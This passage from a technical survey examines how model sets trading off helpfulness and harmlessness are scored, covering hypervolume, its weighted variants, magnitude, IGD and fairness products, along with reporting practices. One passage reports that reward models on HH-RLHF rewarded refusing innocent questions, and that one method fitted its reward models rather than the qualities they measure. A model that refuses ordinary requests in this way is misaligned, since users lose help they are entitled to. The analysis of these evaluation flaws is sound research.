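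Measurement error also inflates measured hypervolume. Suppose two settings of a model both have a true score of (1, 1), and the reference point is (0, 0). The true hypervolume is 1. If chance makes one setting appear to score (1.05, 0.95) and the other (0.95, 1.05), the average score on each axis is still 1, but the measured hypervolume is 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 1.09. The upward errors add more area than the downward errors remove, because each setting covers most of the area the other loses.

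The inflation grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of test prompts. It matters most for sets whose settings are nearly alike, because noise makes them look more spread out than they are. Mukherjee and colleagues' plots may have the same problem. Dividing 200 prompts into clusters leaves fewer prompts for each point, and a front made of the best points will tend to include those that scored well by chance.

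### Errors in the reward models

Using more prompts and seeds doesn't help if the reward models are wrong. To test for this, Lee and colleagues took the responses that every method had already generated for harmlessness and helpfulness and rescored them with reward models that had not been used in training.

MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets, but RiC's front collapsed and fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. RiC learns to hit target values from particular reward models, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it had fitted those models rather than the qualities they are meant to measure. RiC already had the smallest hypervolume on this pair of objectives, so the collapse widened the gap but did not change the ranking. RiC's tie with Panacea on humour and its third place in summarisation are less secure because they were measured with the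 original reward models.

Changing the scorer can also change how methods rank. Tan and colleagues scored balanced settings with reward models and with a large language model acting as judge. On the larger of their two base models, GAPO, a method that adjusts conflicting training signals, averaged 0.70 over both objectives under the reward models, while a model trained on a single objective averaged 0.34. Under the judge, the single-objective model scored slightly higher than GAPO, at 7.13 against 7.03. Tan and colleagues' own method came first under both scorers. They regard the lack of a standard way to evaluate such trade-offs as a main limitation of the field, partly because it is hard to tell a better front from one that overfits the reward models.

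Reward errors can make a front look wider than it is. The clearest case is HH-RLHF, where rewarding refusals of innocent questions made settings with a high weight on harmlessness appear to extend the safe end of the front. Under the new scorers, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both objectives. A distant reference point would have given these settings extra hypervolume for appearing to reach the safe end, even though many of them were neither safer nor more helpful than a setting nearer the middle.

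## Corrections to hypervolume and other scores for a model set

Hypervolume counts every part of score space equally, so maximizing it spaces models unevenly on curved fronts. Researchers have proposed weighting the area differently, adding other quantities to it, or replacing it with a different score.

### Weighted hypervolume

Zitzler, Brockhoff and Thiele introduced *weighted hypervolume* in 2007. The analyst gives every point of score space a positive weight w(h, s), and a set's score is the total weight of the region it dominates:

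HV_w(A, r) = ∫∫ w(h, s) dh ds, over the region above r that A dominates

A weight of 1 everywhere gives ordinary hypervolume. With that weight and the reference point a tenth of the range below the nadir, the mirror-image cautious and permissive sets on the straight front both score 0.43. If area above a harmlessness of 0.5 counts double, the cautious set scores 0.56 and the permissive set stays at 0.43. Auger and colleagues note that the score still agrees with dominance, because any extra region that a better set dominates has some weight.

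In a large hypervolume-optimal set, every gap g misses the same area, ½mg², where m is the steepness. With weights, that missed area counts w times, so ½wmg² must be the same everywhere and g is proportional to 1/√(mw). The density of models along the h axis is therefore

density at h = √(m·w) / (the integral of √(m·w) over the whole front)

where w is the weight at the front. Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009), in *Investigating and Exploiting the Bias of the Weighted Hypervolume*, proved this and then used the formula in reverse, to find the weight that produces a desired spacing. Dividing by √(1 + m²) converts the density to one along the curve, and the result is constant when

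w ∝ (1 + m²)/m

This weight is 2 at steepness 1, 4.25 at steepness 4 or 1/4, and 9.1 at steepness 9. The density of models grows only with the square root of the weight, so a developer who wants models twice as close together in some region must make the weight there four times as large.

Some fronts become flat or vertical at their ends, where the weight the formula requires for even spacing grows without limit. On the quarter circle, the weight is 29 times as large one degree from the end as in the middle. When Auger and colleagues tried to get even spacing on a circular front, the result was furthest from even at the ends.

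Weighting for evenness also gives up one of hypervolume's advantages, which is that doubling every harmlessness score leaves the ranking unchanged. The doubling doubles m, which changes (1 + m²)/m by different factors in different places, so recalculating the weights afterward can change the ranking.

The larger obstacle is that the analyst must know the front before choosing the weights. Auger and colleagues divided score space into 90 wedges, gave each a constant weight and ran a search for 50 solutions. When they knew the front, the solutions closely matched the requested density. The density was wrong when they assumed a straight front and the real one was curved, and also when the assumed front had the right shape but was in the wrong place. For even spacing, assuming a straight front has no effect, because m is then constant, so w is too, and the score is ordinary hypervolume.

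Even with a known front, the correction would rarely matter when comparing language models, because the variation between training runs is larger than the effect of uneven spacing. Weights are more useful for representing what users want.

### Who should choose the weights

*Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume* (Auger, Bader and colleagues, 2009) treats the weight w as a probability distribution. This fits the reading of hypervolume in which each user sets a minimum for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. If w describes how common each pair of minimums is, the weighted hypervolume is the share of users for whom at least one model meets both minimums.

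This also makes the score easy to estimate. The analyst draws pairs of minimums at random from the distribution and counts how many the set satisfies. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, regardless of the weights or the number of objectives. Auger and colleagues used one kind of distribution to emphasize a single objective and another to emphasize a preferred point, and tested the method with up to 25 objectives.

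A developer could base the distribution on a survey of users or on the requirements in contracts. Researchers who are comparing their own method with others shouldn't choose it after seeing the results. If neither of two sets dominates the other, each dominates some area that the other misses, and putting enough weight on one set's area gives that set the higher score. The score would still agree with dominance, so that agreement doesn't prevent researchers from choosing a distribution that favors their own method. The people responsible for the users should choose the distribution and publish it before the test.

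### The magnitude of dominated sets

*The Magnitude of Dominated Sets* (Emmerich, 2026) proposes measuring the dominated region by its *magnitude*, a mathematical notion of size that generalises counting. In a finite set, two points at distance d have a similarity of e^(−d). Each point has a weight, chosen so that, for every point, the weights of all the points multiplied by their similarities to it add up to 1. The magnitude is the sum of the weights. For two points, it is 2/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 1 when they coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart.

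Mathematicians extend the definition to solid regions by approximating them with finite sets. If distance is the sum of the differences in each score, a line of length L has magnitude 1 + L/2 and a rectangle has the product of the magnitudes of its sides. For the region that a model set dominates, this gives

magnitude = 1 + (best h + best s)/2 + HV/4

with scores measured from the reference point. The three models in the first worked example have a magnitude of 1 + 0.9 + 0.1375 = 2.04.

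Emmerich proves that magnitude agrees strictly with dominance, even for a model that ties with the reference point on one objective. Such a model adds no area, but it can still raise the best score on the other objective.

Magnitude ranks sets as ordinary hypervolume does with the reference point two units lower on each objective. Lowering the reference point by c on both objectives adds c × (best h + best s) + c² to the hypervolume, and with c = 2 the total is exactly four times the magnitude. The two rankings also match for more objectives, where Emmerich's formula adds the hypervolumes of the set for every smaller group of objectives.

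This explains the results on where the models go. On a straight front where each score has a range of 4, with the reference point at the nadir, the eight models with the largest hypervolume leave a gap of 4/9 at each end. The eight with the largest magnitude include both ends and are spaced 4/7 apart. Two units are half the range here, and a set of eight needs only a seventh of the range to keep both ends. Emmerich states the result for any number of models, but it fails for two, which need the full range to keep both ends. Two models at the ends have a magnitude of 5, and moving each 2/3 of a unit inward raises it to 5.33.

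On a curved front that becomes flat at one end and vertical at the other, no finite reference point makes the set with the highest hypervolume include the ends, so the set with the highest magnitude can't include them either. In Emmerich's test with eight models, the best score on each objective fell short of the maximum by 0.8% of the range with hypervolume and 0.2% with magnitude.

The two units are units of score, so the ranking changes with the scale. Take the wide and narrow sets on the straight front, which tie when the reference point is a tenth of the range below the nadir:

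| Scale | Magnitude of the wide set | Magnitude of the narrow set |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 1 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| The same scores from 0 to 100 | 916 | 996 |

Writing the scores as percentages reverses the ranking. With scores from 0 to 1, the reference point is in effect two ranges below the nadir, and only a ninth of the implied users care about both objectives.

Emmerich started searches from the ten-model lattice on the triangular front for three objectives, with the reference point at the nadir. The search for higher hypervolume moved the six models on the sides inwards, while the search for higher magnitude found no step that improved it. Emmerich conjectures that such lattices are stationary for magnitude, meaning that small moves give no first-order gain.

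Moving the central model of the lattice all the way to one side of the triangle, and spacing the models on that side evenly, raises the magnitude from 2.755 to 2.760. In the new set, every model scores the minimum on at least one objective, so a user who wants some helpfulness, some harmlessness and some humour has no suitable model. Emmerich acknowledges that the extra terms may introduce an unwanted bias towards the boundary.

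### Inverted generational distance

A different approach does without a reference point. *Inverted generational distance*, or IGD, starts from a reference front R, which is a list of points that represent the true front. For each point in R, the analyst finds the distance to the nearest model, and then averages:

IGD(R, A) = average over r in R of (the smallest ‖r − a‖ among the models a in A)

If each point in R stands for a user, IGD is the average distance from a user to the nearest model, so it measures coverage directly, and lower is better. When R covers the whole front evenly, the evenly spaced sets U, K and M on the quarter circle score 0.131, 0.110 and 0.098. M, the best placement when demand is unknown, scores best, and IGD doesn't require choosing a distance below the nadir.

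However, IGD can give a dominated set a better score than the set that dominates it. Suppose R covers the straight front h + s = 1 evenly, and each set contains one model. A model at (0.8, 0.2) has an IGD of 0.48, while one at (0.7, 0.2) has 0.45. The second model is equally safe and less helpful, but it gets the better score because it is closer to the middle of the front. Like sparsity, IGD also depends on the units of the scores, because it uses distances.

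The true front is unknown for language models, so analysts often build R by pooling the results of all the methods and discarding the dominated ones. Failed training runs do no harm because they are discarded, but every undominated model becomes part of the standard for judging the others.

The cautious set, with helpfulness 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the permissive set, with 0.6, 0.8 and 1, show the effect. If a third method enters with two models on the same front, the result depends on where they are:

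| Models of the third method | IGD of the cautious set | IGD of the permissive set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Helpfulness 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Helpfulness 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The third method determines which of the first two scores better, even though their own results don't change. A method that submits many models has a further advantage, because its distance to each of its own points in R is zero. Tan and colleagues report both IGD and hypervolume for aligned models, but one can't fully serve as a check on the other if both depend on which methods are compared. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their extra measures, the share of a model's settings that are not dominated by any of its other settings.

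### Fairness between several parties

To keep an average from hiding a large loss to one party, Zhao and colleagues adapt the Nash product from bargaining theory, which multiplies the parties' gains instead of adding them:

score = product over parties m of (C − L_m − λ_m × P_m)

L_m is the set's loss for party m, such as its IGD from that party's front. P_m is a penalty for solutions in which party m concedes more than a stated limit, λ_m sets how strict the penalty is, and C is a constant large enough to keep every factor positive.

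To test the new score independently of any search algorithm, Zhao and colleagues built two fixed sets of 100 solutions for two parties whose ideal solutions lie on parallel lines. The biased set has 85 solutions on the first party's line and 15 close to it. The balanced set lies halfway between the lines. The two sets' average hypervolumes were nearly equal, but the new score was higher for the balanced set in every test, with 2 to 20 objectives per party. The balanced set also scored higher with each of five reference points, placed beyond the nadir by 5% to 100% of the range. Zhao and colleagues caution that the score's values still changed a lot with the reference point.

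The test shows that multiplication penalises imbalance in a case built to be imbalanced. The size of the penalty depends on C, although Zhao and colleagues write that C doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose one set has losses of 1 and 4 for the two parties, and another has 2.6 for both. With C = 5, the products are 4 and 5.76, so the balanced set scores higher. With C = 100, they are 9,504 and 9,487, and the unbalanced set scores higher because its total loss is smaller. Zhao and colleagues set C just above the largest loss in ten runs of a standard search algorithm, so the size of the penalty depends on how badly that algorithm did.

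They replace each factor with the party's hypervolume divided by the best that any compared method achieved when the fronts are unknown. Adding a method can change these scores but not the ranking of the existing methods, provided the reference point stays fixed, because every method's product is divided by the same number. Rescaling one party's objectives doesn't affect the ranking either.

The analyst still has to decide who counts as a party. In the earlier example of an equal set (3.90 for both parties) and an unequal one (5.42 and 2.06), the products are 15.2 and 11.2, so the equal set scores higher. If the analyst splits the first party into two groups with the same interests, the products become 59.3 and 60.5, and the unequal set scores higher. A developer who treated hospitals and security teams as parties would also have to decide how many kinds of hospital to list.

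### Repairs to how researchers report hypervolume

Researchers can also keep ordinary hypervolume and report it better. None of the corrections below would detect a preference control that does nothing, or an objective the evaluator has counted twice, because those faults are in the input scores.

The easiest correction is to choose the reference point before the test, so that researchers can't adjust it afterwards to favor their own method. But two laboratories that choose different points in good faith can still rank the same model sets differently.

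Plotting hypervolume against the distance of the reference point deals with that problem by showing every choice at once. The clearest version plots the differences between methods, which are straight lines when there are two objectives. Readers can then see whether a ranking depends on how much weight is given to reaching the ends of the front. The plot doesn't show how much weight that should get, and where the lines cross, there is no single winner to report.

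Researchers could skip the plot and publish three numbers for each method: the hypervolume at one stated reference point, the best helpfulness and the best harmlessness. From these, a reader could calculate the hypervolume for any lower reference point, and exactly how far the point must move before Bone Soups overtakes MAESTRO on harmlessness and helpfulness. The published returns allow only an estimate of that distance. Emmerich's formula implies that seven numbers are enough for three objectives (the volume, the area for each pair of objectives and the three best scores), but that ten objectives would take 1,023.

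Comparing equal numbers of models removes the advantage of submitting more settings. On the straight front with the reference point at the nadir, the best five models have a hypervolume of 0.417 and the best twenty have 0.476, although the models are no better. The analyst must then choose which models to keep. For two objectives, Auger and colleagues give an exact method that avoids the errors of greedy selection. A model's contribution depends only on its two neighbours, so the best subset of t models that starts at a given model consists of that model and one of the best subsets of t − 1 that start further along the front. Working up from single models finds the best subset of any size without trying every combination.

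Picking the best settings on the same prompts that produce the final score favours settings that did well by chance, so the analyst should select on one group of prompts and score on another. For a single adjustable model, selection also hides the settings that work badly. A fairer comparison tests every such model at the same settings, chosen in advance, and counts every setting in the score.

The last correction divides a set's hypervolume by the largest hypervolume that the same number of models could reach. Jiang and colleagues do something similar for simulated city planning, where they can sometimes list every possible outcome, but they divide by the hypervolume of the whole front. On the straight front, their method would give five perfectly placed models 83% and twenty 95%. Dividing by the hypervolume of the best set of the same size gives both sets 100%.

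A percentage of this kind shows how much room for improvement remains, which a raw hypervolume doesn't. It still depends on the reference point, as the straight-front versions of U, K and M show:

| Reference point below the nadir | U (reaches both ends) | K (stops a full gap short) | M (stops half a gap short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 100% | 98% |
| 1/3 of the range | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| 1 full range | 100% | 90% | 94% |

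The percentages at several distances are more informative together than any one of them alone. M is never more than 6% below the best possible set, however far away the reference point is, while K is 10% below it at a full range and U is 17% below it at the nadir. An analyst who can't justify a particular distance has a reason to choose M.

The calculation requires the true front, which researchers know for artificial test problems but not for language models. Jiang and colleagues go back to raw hypervolume when a problem is too large to enumerate. If researchers use the pooled front of all the methods instead, adding a strong new method can lower the percentages of all the existing ones. The existing methods stay in the same order if their sets are equal in size, because they share a denominator, but the order can change if the sets differ in size, such as five models and twenty.
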